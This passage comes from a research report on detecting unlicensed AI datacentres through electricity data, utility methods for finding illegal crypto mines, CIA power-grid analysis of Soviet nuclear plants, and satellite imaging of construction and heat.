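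SMUD argued that its data was too coarse to raise the same concern. Its meters record one reading an hour, and its lawyers said the residents' own expert had long held that readings more than half an hour apart don't invade privacy. But hourly readings were frequent enough to show a 12-hour lighting cycle, which is why the police wanted them. They would also show that a load never drops at night.

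### Does a business get the same protection?

Much of this protection applies to homes, and businesses get less. In Arkinstall, the chief justice limited his ruling to "residential premises", according to Media Awareness Project's *Appeal Court Busts Grow-Op Search Law*. *Regulatory search may require warrant* (2010), a post on a Canadian legal blog, notes that regulatory searches generally need no advance approval from a judge, but that the court made an exception here because the search intruded on privacy.

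American law draws a similar line. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court let environmental inspectors photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant, and in Kyllo it treated that case as different partly because an industrial site lacks the special status of a home. But since Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), safety inspectors have usually needed a warrant to enter the private areas of a business that refuses them, although they can get one with less evidence than the police need in a criminal case. The courts make an exception for closely regulated industries, such as mining. A licensing law might bring datacentres under that exception, but it's unclear whether the exception would cover a building that its owner calls a cold store before anyone has shown that it contains computers.

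The statute that decided the Sacramento case may protect businesses too, since the judgment refers to "customer information", not only to household records. If it does, a Californian official couldn't count on getting a list of every business with a load above 1 MW by asking a public utility as the police did. A datacentre law would have to give the official explicit power to obtain the list.

### What carries over to datacentres

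The most obvious difference between a datacentre and an indoor cannabis farm is size. A 1 MW datacentre uses about 257 times as much electricity as Sacramento's threshold for a suspicious home, so no pool or air conditioner can explain it. An investigator could exclude households and start with a much shorter list of large customers. On that list, factories and cold stores could be mistaken for datacentres, and Sacramento's error rates don't cover them.

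The comparison is closer for small datacentres. Sixteen H100s in a house would use nearly seven times SMUD's threshold, so the house would have appeared on the first list every time. The second filter would then have removed it, because that filter kept only homes with a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, and computers running day and night have neither. An analyst could look for a flat load instead, but that would rule out fewer innocent customers than the lighting-cycle filter did, because many businesses have a flat load and few homes have a lighting cycle.

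A grower could also hide the lighting cycle by keeping two rooms of mature plants and lighting one by day and the other by night, so that the lamps draw the same power around the clock. The house would still use a lot of electricity, but its steady load would look less like a cannabis farm's and more like a server room's.

More efficient lamps also weakened the signal. The city says its police changed the threshold several times, most recently in 2022, because growers were using more efficient equipment to avoid detection. The threshold fell by 60% over the programme, from 7,000 to 2,800 kWh, and each reduction put more ordinary homes above it. Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Omaha site suggest that chips are improving faster than that, so a fixed threshold for datacentres would go out of date sooner.

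Sacramento's letters might work better against datacentres than they did against farms. A letter costs almost nothing and gives an innocent customer a chance to explain, but it also warns a guilty one. A grower can empty a house in a day or two. The operator of a 1 MW datacentre can truck the servers away too, but removing the transformers and cooling plant takes much longer, and the metered load would drop sharply just after the letter arrived.

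Some growers avoided the lists by stealing electricity, which kept their bills normal. SMUD had a separate unit that used its own software to look for signs of theft and also answered the police requests for lists. If a datacentre operator stole electricity, the utility would have to rely on the feeder's energy balance instead of bills.

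## How well have utilities found unlicensed cryptocurrency mines?

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers, so the search for unlicensed mines is the closest precedent for finding unlicensed datacentres. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), identified 13,827 mining premises between 2020 and August 2025. But most of the mines utilities have found were running on stolen electricity, and nobody knows how many mines they missed.

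### How a mine differs from an AI datacentre

A mining machine repeatedly runs the same short formula with different inputs until one gives a result that the currency's network accepts. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) describes five generations of mining hardware. The first two used ordinary processors and graphics chips. The latest two use chips that can run only the mining formula, so an operator who wants to switch to AI has to replace the machines. Shakoor's figures for the newest generation imply that each machine draws 2.1 to 3.3 kW, compared with 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s.

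Cryptocurrency mines and AI datacentres both have a high, flat load. Lawful mines often switch off when electricity is expensive, but a mine that steals its electricity has no reason to, so its load should be flatter. A mine also has to stay connected to a mining pool, an online service that divides the work and rewards among miners. Investigators can look for this internet traffic, though Shakoor notes that miners disguise it. An AI training run doesn't need such a connection once its data is on site.

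Cost is probably the most important difference between these mines and AI datacentres. In July 2026 Thai investigators seized about 1,900 mining machines and valued them at around 200 million baht, according to Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026). At 2.1 to 3.3 kW each, the machines would draw 4 to 6 MW. At an assumed 32 baht to the dollar, their value was between $1 million and $1.6 million per megawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost of an AI datacentre, including the building, at $44 million per megawatt.

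Cryptocurrency miners have more reason to steal electricity than AI datacentre operators do, because electricity is a larger share of their costs. The Thai miners allegedly stole more than 280 million baht of electricity, which is more than their machines were worth. For an AI datacentre, a year's electricity costs only about 4% as much as building and equipping the site.

### What TNB counted in Malaysia

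Malaysia doesn't ban cryptocurrency mining. Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025) reports that no specific law governs it, but that tampering with or bypassing a meter is an offence. The deputy home minister, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Deputy Home Minister*, said that mining without the required licences is also illegal. The published cases are about stolen electricity.

The figure of 13,827 premises comes from a parliamentary reply in November 2025. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) puts the matching loss at 4.57 billion ringgit (RM), or about RM331,000 per premises. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) calls the premises suspected mining sites, while Daily Express says they had illegally used power to mine, so it's unclear how many inspectors had confirmed.

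Other official figures for the losses are lower. A deputy energy minister put them at RM700 million a year in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), while the parliamentary reply implies RM806 million a year. Malaysian police gave a total of only RM441.6 million for electricity theft from 2020 to September 2024. That total may cover only their 2,091 joint raids with TNB in that period, or about RM211,000 per raid. If so, it doesn't conflict with the total in the parliamentary reply.

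The number of cases a year probably quadrupled between 2018 and 2020, and was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2020. A TNB statement in The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms* gives 610 cases for 2018 and 2,397 for 2024. Sinnappan (2021), in *5,278 crypto-related electricity theft cases detected from 2018*, gives 1,160 for 2018, 1,043 for 2019, 2,465 for 2020 and 610 for the first half of 2021. Sinnappan's figures for 2018 and 2021 are probably swapped, because the article also says that miners accounted for 2.68% of 23,796 meter-tampering cases in 2018, or about 640.

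TNB attributes part of the rise to nationwide raids, so the case numbers reflect how hard it searched as well as how many mines there were.

These mines were small. TNB told Sinnappan that the average mine had about 90 machines, each using 32 kWh a day. Such a mine would draw 120 kW, as much as about 72 H100s with cooling, which is below the 100 H100-equivalents at which *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. More recent sites seem to have fewer machines. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) counts 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid.

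A mine of this size fits in a house. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that police in the state of Johor found 71 machines in three houses and a shop-house in July 2026. TNB estimated its loss at RM67,502 over about a month. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, each building drew 47 kW on average, about 40 times as much as an average US home.

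The average loss also gives a rough idea of how long mines ran before TNB found them. At the same assumed price, the average loss of RM331,000 corresponds to 661,000 kWh. A 120 kW mine would use that in about 230 days, and a mine with 25 machines like those in Johor would take about 420 days. A few large mines could raise the average a lot, so the typical mine may have run for less time.

### How did the Malaysian cases begin?

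TNB has installed meters at some of its distribution transformers in a pilot project, so it can use the energy balance method there. A 120 kW mine that bypassed its meter would leave a large gap at a transformer whose other customers draw 100 kW. Shakoor points out that the method needs a smart meter at every customer and accurate clocks in all the meters. If one factory still has an old meter that staff read once a month, the utility can't calculate an hourly balance for that transformer.

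Smart meters can also quickly reveal tampering by individual customers, and TNB says it continuously analyses their consumption patterns to find suspiciously high use.

TNB also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of premises where it suspects miners of stealing electricity, and uses it to choose where to inspect. This is useful because the account holder is often not the person mining. The Star reports that more than 60 owners of houses and shops in the state of Perak received bills of between RM30,000 and RM1.2 million because their tenants had been mining. In Johor, police believe that one man managed all four buildings. If TNB finds a suspect like him at one address, the database could lead it to his other addresses even if their meter readings look normal.

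TNB doesn't publish how many cases began with a meter reading, a complaint, a raid or a fire. The best source on meters is *Meter pintar kesan 5,133 kes curi elektrik, kerugian RM41 juta*, a Malay-language news report, which says that smart meters and transformer meters led to 5,133 cases of electricity theft from 2021 to 2025, with losses of RM41 million. These cases include ordinary theft as well as mining, so fewer than 5,133 of them involved mining.

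Even if all 5,133 cases were mines, they would account for at most about 45% of the mining premises that TNB identified after 2020. The RM41 million lost in these cases is only about 1% of the reported mining losses. The average loss was RM8,000, about two weeks of mining in one of the Johor buildings, so either the meters caught mines very early or most of the thieves weren't miners.

Complaints probably led to only a small share of the mining cases TNB found. TNB reported 1,699 complaints about mining from 2020 to 2024 and gave the average as "340 per month". The average must be a mistake, because 1,699 complaints over five years is about 340 a year. TNB found an average of 2,303 mining cases a year in the same period, so complaints can have led to at most 15% of them, unless one complaint sometimes exposed several mines.

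Raids usually follow a lead from another source. Sinnappan reports 92 joint raids in the first half of 2021. That is far fewer than the number of cases on either reading of the swapped figures, so TNB evidently dealt with most cases without a raid. Officials often warn that illegal wiring causes fires, but they don't say how many mines were discovered because of a fire.

That leaves a large share of cases with no published account of how they were found. Some probably came from routine inspections, the tenant database, or the drones and handheld thermal cameras that TNB also uses. The Johor case began with intelligence that police and TNB gathered.

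### A theft of several megawatts in Thailand

Most of the 1,900 machines in Thailand were in two warehouses in Samut Sakhon, near Bangkok. The operators had connected to a 22 kV line on the high-voltage side of the transformers, so almost none of the electricity went through the meters. Thai Examiner reports that the case began when engineers at a local office of the Provincial Electricity Authority noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses. Since the bills included almost none of this consumption, the engineers must have noticed it some other way.

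The table compares this operation with the Malaysian mines. The second-to-last column gives the number of H100s that would draw the same power, including the power for cooling.

| Site | Machines | Power | H100s with the same power | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Malaysian mine, as TNB described it in 2021 | 90 | 120 kW | 72 | About 230 days (estimate) |
| Average of the four buildings in Johor, 2026 | 18 | 47 kW | 28 | About a month |
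| Warehouses in Thailand, 2026 | 1,900 | 4–6 MW | 2,400–3,800 | More than a year |

In theory, the Thai theft should have been the easiest of these to find. The miners took several times as much power as the 1 MW theft in the earlier feeder example, yet investigators believe they operated for over a year. The utility may have compared its feeder readings with its bills too rarely, or the records may have been too poor for the comparison to work. Investigators are also looking into possible links to public servants, and help from an insider would explain the delay.

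### Kuwait, Iran and Russia

In Kuwait, the clearest evidence came after the authorities raided mines in a 2025 crackdown, when electricity use in Al-Wafrah, an area in the south of the country, reportedly fell by more than half. If nothing else changed, the mines had more than doubled the area's electricity use, well above the one-fifth increase at which a new load stands out clearly against forecast errors.

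The drop in consumption also includes mines that switched off before anyone reached them. A utility could estimate their load by subtracting the power draw of the machines that police seized from the total drop. If consumption fell by 10 MW and the seized machines drew 4 MW, mines that closed or moved without being caught would account for roughly 6 MW. This works only if the weather and other demand stayed about the same.

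Iran licenses cryptocurrency mining, but an official has said that 95% of the country's 427,000 active machines operate illegally. *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid* estimates that mining uses about 2.8% of Iran's electricity. Despite this load, the state utility relies partly on informants, and in August 2025 it offered them 1 million toman (about $24) for each unauthorised machine they reported.

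Some Iranian mines are harder to detect because they replace another load. Shakoor describes factory owners who shut down parts of a production line that earn less than mining would, and who run mining machines on holidays. The factory's total consumption hardly changes, so comparing it with the previous year's doesn't reveal the mining. An AI datacentre could hide in a factory in the same way, though the output check described earlier might catch it if the factory reported lower sales.

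www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025) reports that some miners in Russia pay the wrong price for electricity by signing household contracts and then connecting up to 200 kW of equipment. A load of that size should be obvious to a utility that checks its household accounts. CryptoRank reports that a grid official in Dagestan, in southern Russia, blamed hidden mines for overloading substations that used to have plenty of spare capacity. He said no other explanation was possible, but electric heating or new buildings could also overload a substation.

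### Can software recognise a mine from its meter readings?

Several researchers have tried to identify miners from meter readings, which would also help find those who pay for their electricity. Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri (2025), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, tested their method on 58 real customers of a distribution company in Iran's Markazi province, 41 with mining machines and 17 without. Every 15 minutes, the meters recorded real power, reactive power (power that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work) and power factor, which is close to 1 when reactive power is small relative to real power.

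They then added information about how each customer's readings changed over time. Dynamic mode decomposition looks for a matrix A that best predicts each set of readings from the previous one:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ A xₜ

Here xₜ is the set of readings at time t. The eigenvectors of A are patterns in the readings, and each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern grows, shrinks or oscillates. A constant load has an eigenvalue of 1, so the eigenvalues can help distinguish a steady mine from a household whose use rises and falls.

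The best algorithm that sorted customers into two groups without labelled examples was 62% accurate with the ordinary meter readings and 74% accurate with the added patterns. Algorithms that learned from labelled examples reached 79% and 85%. But 41 of the 58 customers were miners, so classifying every customer as a miner would have been 71% accurate. At 74% accuracy, the best algorithm without labelled examples classified 43 customers correctly, only two more. The added patterns also made this algorithm wrongly flag more lawful customers.

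A sample of 17 lawful customers is too small to establish a useful false-alarm rate. Even if a method cleared all 17, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the best method correctly classified 85% of miners and 85% of other customers, and one customer in 1,000 had a mine, only about one alarm in 177 would be real. The company's known miners may also have been the easiest to find, in which case the algorithms learned little about the others.

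In an earlier study, *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, Amiri and Askari (2022) used data from the same company. They extracted combinations of readings that often occurred together, then trained a decision tree on how frequently each customer showed them. They report better accuracy than the company's existing systems, but write that many normal customers behave very much like customers with illegal mining machines. Shakoor explains that water pumps and even electric heaters cause many of the false alarms in this kind of method, because their readings look similar to those of mining machines.

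Dindar and Gül (2022), in *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*, propose looking for the acoustic noise or harmonics of mining machines instead. Shakoor is sceptical of this too, because other equipment produces similar noise and harmonics, and signals from different customers mix on the network. www1.ru reports 98% accuracy for a smart meter from South Ural State University, but this is the developers' own claim. It can't be compared with the Iranian results without a false-alarm rate and the share of miners in the test.

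### Detecting theft is different from detecting computing

Qiang Tang, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told DW that the problem in South-East Asia is power theft, not mining itself, which is legal in most of the region. Much of the research also treats theft as the problem. In *Research on monitoring technology of power stealing behavior in bitcoin mining*, for example, Kang, Shang and colleagues (2022) set out to find miners who steal electricity.

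Most of TNB's methods would miss an unlicensed datacentre that paid its bill. The transformer reading would match the total from customers' meters, and the smart meter would record no tampering. The tenant database would help only if the operator had stolen electricity before. TNB could still notice the site's high consumption, and neighbours could complain about fan noise, but neither would show that the building contained AI servers.

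The Chinese patent *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium* describes a test closer to what a datacentre search would need. It flags a customer whose average daily consumption stays above a set level for several days and varies by less than a set amount. The test doesn't depend on electricity being missing, so it could find a datacentre that pays for its electricity. It would also flag cold stores and the other lawful users with similar consumption described earlier.

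A second test in the patent compares a power station's output with the electricity it sends to the grid. A large gap could mean that the station is supplying a mine directly, so this test could find a site that never appears in the utility's customer accounts.

These cases don't show what share of mines utilities find. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that Malaysia's loss figure is probably a lower bound because it covers only premises that someone found and inspected. TNB's average of 2,303 cases a year would be about 82% of all mines if another 500 went undetected, but only about 10% if 20,000 did. TNB also hasn't published how many inspections found nothing, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

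A utility could estimate the total if it recorded how it found each mine. Suppose complaints led to 300 mines in a year and transformer meters led to 1,000, with 60 mines on both lists. If the two methods were independent, the total would be roughly:

N ≈ (300 × 1,000) ÷ 60 = 5,000

The utility would know of 1,240 mines, or about a quarter of the estimated total. But the methods probably aren't independent, because a large, noisy mine is more likely to appear on both lists, and that makes the estimate too low. A mine that paid its bill would never appear on the transformer list, so the calculation couldn't estimate the number of such mines.

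## Has electricity use ever revealed a secret state programme?

Foreign governments have used electricity to measure secret nuclear sites, but in the best-documented case they already knew roughly where the sites were. In 1959 a CIA analyst estimated the power supply of a Soviet uranium enrichment plant to within about 10%, without seeing any meter readings. Enrichment later moved to a technology that needs roughly a tenth of the power, and a small plant using it draws no more electricity than an ordinary business.

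### Why early enrichment plants needed so much power

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Almost all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only about 1% heavier. Gaseous diffusion separates the two isotopes by weight. Compressors force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often.

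Writing in Physics Today (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp put the gain from each pass at no more than a factor of 1.004. To get from 0.7% to 90%, a plant has to multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1,270. The smallest possible number of passes, n, follows from:

1.004ⁿ = 1,270, so n ≈ 1,790

A real plant needs more, because it sends part of the gas back at every stage. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) lists 4,080 stages for the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Compressors must restore the gas pressure at each stage, and this compression turns over 90% of the plant's electricity into heat.

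Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units (SWU), which reflect both the amount of uranium and how far the plant has enriched it. A diffusion plant uses 2,300 to 3,000 kWh per SWU, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 208 SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg as enough for a weapon. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, making that much in a year takes an average of:

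25 × 208 × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.5 MW

This is slightly less power than 1,000 H100s draw, including cooling. The big Cold War plants used far more electricity because they produced much more enriched uranium. Portsmouth drew about 2,260 MW at full capacity, and could have supplied about 1,600 weapons a year if it had made only weapon-grade uranium. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

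### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

The Soviet Union built its nuclear cities deep in forests and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. But a diffusion plant still needed power stations and high-voltage lines. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), a then-secret article in the same journal, gives the fullest account of how the CIA used them as evidence.

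Henry Lowenhaupt studied Soviet nuclear sites for the CIA. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Urals power system's control room in Sverdlovsk, with a large diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off the edges of the diagram.

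Reeves wanted to know how much power went to a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and an unidentified atomic site near Nizhnyaya Tura. A plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the figures would indicate how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making. CIA economists were trying to estimate the same figures by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation. Lowenhaupt recalls that managers doubted that either method would work.

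Reeves first recognised the Kama hydroelectric station on the diagram. Its 24 small generators made its panel unusually long, and he knew the layout of its transmission lines from a Soviet trade journal. According to published reports, two of those lines ran to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. He followed them across the diagram to identify that substation, then traced another line from there to the South Urals power station.

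He could then test his reading of the symbols. The South Urals panel had eight dots where he expected generators, and a British delegation had counted eight generators there in 1957. The panel for another station had five dots, matching the five generators the delegation had counted there. He concluded that the diagram probably covered all of the Urals and the neighbouring regions, with north on the left, and showed mainly lines of 110 and 220 kV.

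The lines missing from the photograph were harder to place. Reeves plotted reports from returned prisoners of war on a map, and used pictures from camera balloons that showed where power lines cut through the forest. He also found a copy of the magazine photograph that showed more of the top edge, which let him infer a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk. According to a Soviet anniversary book, a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" had opened in 1951. When Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead.

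He took about five months to interpret the photograph. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 prisoner-of-war reports, four reports by visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959 he calculated the supply to each site from the power lines and the stations that fed them. An American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites that July.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 photographs showed |
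|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, ±15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, ±30% | Cloud hid the site |
| Near Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations as predicted, at a weapons factory and store |

If the estimate was 10% too high, the true figure was about 910 MW, which is within Reeves's margin. But the CIA based its check on aerial photographs, not Soviet meter readings. If both estimates relied on the same assumptions about the lines and substations, they could share an error that the comparison wouldn't reveal.

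### Did electricity lead the CIA to the plants?

Reeves's job was to study the power supply around sites that the CIA already knew or suspected. He measured the Verkh Neyvinsk plant but didn't discover it. He came closest to discovery when he observed that the three sites had large substations that no city needed. An analyst who had never heard of the sites might have picked out the same substations, but would have had to rule out ordinary industry. Reeves knew, for example, that a large power station at Kamensk mainly supplied an aluminium plant.

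Electricity helped the CIA decide where to look. In a popular history for the Warfare History Network, Gresham writes that Lowenhaupt concentrated on areas with plenty of water and new dams that could produce more electricity than those areas seemed to need. Interviews with emigrants then pointed to large new facilities near Tomsk in Siberia, and the final proof was a contaminated fur hat. Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs much earlier. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls arguing that they would show how much electricity and cooling water a plant used, but the US secretary of state refused permission for a flight in December 1949.

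The plant's size made this much easier. A 1961 CIA report on reconnaissance photographs put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW, so Verkh Neyvinsk used roughly 15% of what the region could produce. If the economists had estimated total generation at 6,500 MW and ordinary consumption at 5,500 MW, each with an independent error of 5%, the error in the difference would have been about 430 MW, less than half the plant's load. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 17 MW, or 4% of that error, so subtraction would not have found it.

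### Heat from diffusion plants and reactors

The electricity used by a diffusion plant leaves the plant as heat, which an observer can measure without knowing anything about the grid. Zhang and von Hippel studied whether commercial satellites could confirm that known plants had stopped making bomb material. The uranium gas in a diffusion plant is typically kept above 70 °C, because it would condense or freeze if it cooled too far. In American plants, fans draw outside air through the building and blow it out through the roof, making the roof warmer than its surroundings.

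The thermal cameras they considered recorded one temperature for a square of ground 60 to 120 metres wide. If a warm building fills only part of the square, the camera averages it with the cooler ground. The building shows up only if:

A × (T − T₀) ≥ P × D

Here A is the roof's area, T − T₀ is how much warmer the roof is than the ground, P is the area of the square, and D is the smallest temperature difference the camera can detect. The last column of the table applies this to a 1,000 m² roof that lies within a single square.

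| Satellite | Width of square | Smallest detectable difference | Warming needed for a 1,000 m² roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 7–14 °C |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 2–4 °C |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 1.6 °C |

These are minimum values. A roof can also differ in temperature from the ground because it absorbs more sunlight or cools at a different rate after dark, so an analyst would want a larger difference before concluding that a plant was running.

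Portsmouth's three main buildings covered about 36 hectares and typically used 1,000 MW. In a Landsat-5 image from March 1994, their roofs were clearly warmer than the surrounding land. The roofs were fainter in an image from February 1991, perhaps because of a cold wind, but plumes from the cooling towers still showed that the plant was operating. In *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, Bernstein (2001) examined Portsmouth in more detail and judged that an analyst could very likely recognise a large operating plant in clear weather for most of the year, but warned that wind and weather weaken the signal and that a government might try to conceal the heat.

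China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou was harder to detect. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that it drew 86 MW at its final capacity. Its building was 600 metres long but only 60 metres wide. A Landsat-5 image from 1989 showed no warm roof, either because the plant was idle or perhaps because its heat was too weak for that camera to detect. Zhang and von Hippel expected Landsat-7 and ASTER to do better.

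Heat can make plutonium reactors visible too, but it comes from nuclear fission and needn't show up in electricity use. A thermal image from 1987 showed that cooling water discharged into Lake Kyzyltash, beside the plutonium complex the CIA called Kyshtym, was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In 1993 the difference was up to 15 °C.

A large river can hide such a discharge by diluting it. Removing 1 GW of heat with water that warms by 15 °C takes 16 m³ of water a second. Reducing the warming to the 0.2 °C that ASTER can detect would take 75 times as much water, or 1,200 m³ a second. The Yenisei in Siberia carries at least a few thousand cubic metres a second. Zhang and von Hippel note that a reactor producing only 0.03 GW of heat could make enough plutonium for one weapon a year, and many ordinary rivers could hide that much heat.

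Most of this research concerned plants at known locations. *Uranium Signatures*, a guide to detecting enrichment, calls heat "nonspecific" and most useful for seeing when a known site starts or stops. Many kinds of industry give off heat, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell whether an unknown site is nuclear.

### Why centrifuges defeated the method

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning the gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. The Physics Today article gives a gain of 1.2 to 1.5 per machine, so the gas needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon grade, compared with thousands in a diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant also avoids most of the work of compressing the gas.

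The table compares the two technologies. Its figures for electricity per SWU and for the two example plants come from Zhang and von Hippel, and the power needed for one weapon a year is calculated as before.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,300–3,000 kWh | 100–300 kWh |
| Average power for one weapon a year | 1.4–1.8 MW | 60–180 kW |
| Power per square metre of building | 2,600–10,000 W | 150–460 W |
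| Example plant | Portsmouth, typically 1,000 MW | Kahuta in Pakistan, 0.1–0.5 MW |

The 10,000 W figure comes from Physics Today. Portsmouth typically used 1,000 MW, or only about 2,600 W per square metre, but it was running at less than half its capacity. At full power it would have used about 6,200 W per square metre. Even the lowest diffusion figure is more than five times the highest centrifuge figure.

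Pakistan is believed to have made uranium for nuclear weapons at Kahuta. The plant's estimated capacity would be enough for about two or three weapons a year, but it would draw only as much power as 60 to 300 H100s and their cooling. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that the centrifuges would fit into buildings of 650 to 1,100 m² and conclude that the satellites of the time couldn't monitor them. Landsat-5 images of a much larger centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands had also shown no convincing signal, though that plant may have been idle when the images were taken.

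Wood, Glaser and Kemp compare a centrifuge plant's power per square metre to that of an average food services business. They write that a state can put centrifuges in buildings "indistinguishable in appearance from other industrial facilities". In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that these properties make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect, and that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. According to the passage that Milan quotes, a single diesel generator could power a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant wouldn't need a grid connection.

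Secret centrifuge plants have come to light through means other than electricity use. Iran's programme had been running for more than 15 years when non-government sources exposed it in August 2002. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, North Korea never declared its plant at Kangsong, which a research group named publicly in May 2018. In 2024, state media published what appear to be the first pictures from inside the plant.

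Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA identifies suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors who get into a building can then swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, so a datacentre stripped of its servers might leave much less evidence than an enrichment plant.

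### Checking a country's growth figures

For their precedent, the use of energy data to check China's reported growth, Wasil and colleagues cite work by Owyang and Shell. Gaps between the two sets of figures led economists to suspect that the reported growth was too high. With electricity as the measure, the reasoning is roughly:

growth in output ≈ growth in electricity use + growth in output per unit of electricity

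If a government reports 7% economic growth in a year when electricity use rose by 3%, output per unit of electricity must have risen by about 4%. If that ratio normally rises by 1% a year, the report looks doubtful. It could still be true if steelworks closed while banks and software firms expanded, because services use less electricity for the same output.

This check is much easier than finding a datacentre because the economist needs only the total. In a country with an average demand of 1,000 GW, roughly China's level, one percentage point of growth in electricity use is 10 GW. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 0.017 GW, so 10 GW would supply nearly 600 of them.

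Both uses depend on governments reporting their electricity figures honestly. A government may have little reason to falsify them if it doesn't expect anyone to compare them with its growth rate. Under an AI agreement, it would know that other countries were checking, and it could leave a secret site out of both the generation and the consumption totals. The foreign state would then need its own estimate of generation, as the CIA did in the Urals.

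### Is computing more like diffusion or centrifuges?

Chips are also getting more efficient. Epoch AI projects that power per H100-equivalent at Google's Omaha buildings will fall tenfold between 2024 and 2028, about as large a drop as when uranium enrichment moved from diffusion to centrifuges. At the lowest licensing threshold, 100 H100-equivalents, a site with H100s already draws only about 170 kW, as much as a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one weapon a year.

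The largest datacentres are growing even as chips improve. A bomb takes a fixed amount of uranium, so a state that wants only a few bombs can use better technology to build a smaller plant. Companies competing to build the most capable AI have instead used better chips to do more computing. Microsoft's planned Fairwater datacentre would need 3.3 GW, nearly 50% more than the Portsmouth diffusion plant at full capacity. A government secretly trying to keep up with those companies would need a power supply on the scale of the old diffusion plants, but one that wanted just enough computing to break a fixed limit would not.

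Even at that scale, a foreign analyst would have to rule out ordinary uses of the power, a problem Reeves largely avoided. In the Urals in 1959, few ordinary consumers could explain a supply of 1,000 MW to a place with no large city. Today, a new high-voltage line to a remote group of buildings may well supply a lawful datacentre.

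## What do construction, cooling equipment and heat reveal?

A datacentre also leaves evidence outside the electricity records: construction work, cooling equipment that usually stands outdoors, and heat that warms this equipment and the air around it. A foreign government can photograph much of this from space without the utility's help. The evidence can be strong for sites above 10 MW, although analysts usually need a tip about where to look. At 1 MW the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, and at 100 kW it looks like a shop's air conditioning.

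### Clearing the land

Builders usually clear the vegetation from a site before they lay foundations, and free satellite images are sharp enough to show this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) uses images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 metres wide. According to Friedland (2026), the satellites pass over the same place every five days. Most datacentres take 18 to 30 months from first plans to opening, so Sentinel-2 would pass over even an 18-month project about 110 times. If cloud spoiled four images in five, an analyst would still get a clear one about every 25 days.

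Large sites are easy to see at this resolution. Epoch AI outlined the cleared land on Sentinel-2 images and measured 0.39 km² for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, 3.5 km² for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 11 km² for Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana. Colossus, the smallest of the three, covers about 3,900 pixels. A 10 MW datacentre may need only about 2,000 m² of building, or 20 pixels. An analyst could see something new at that size but could not identify it.

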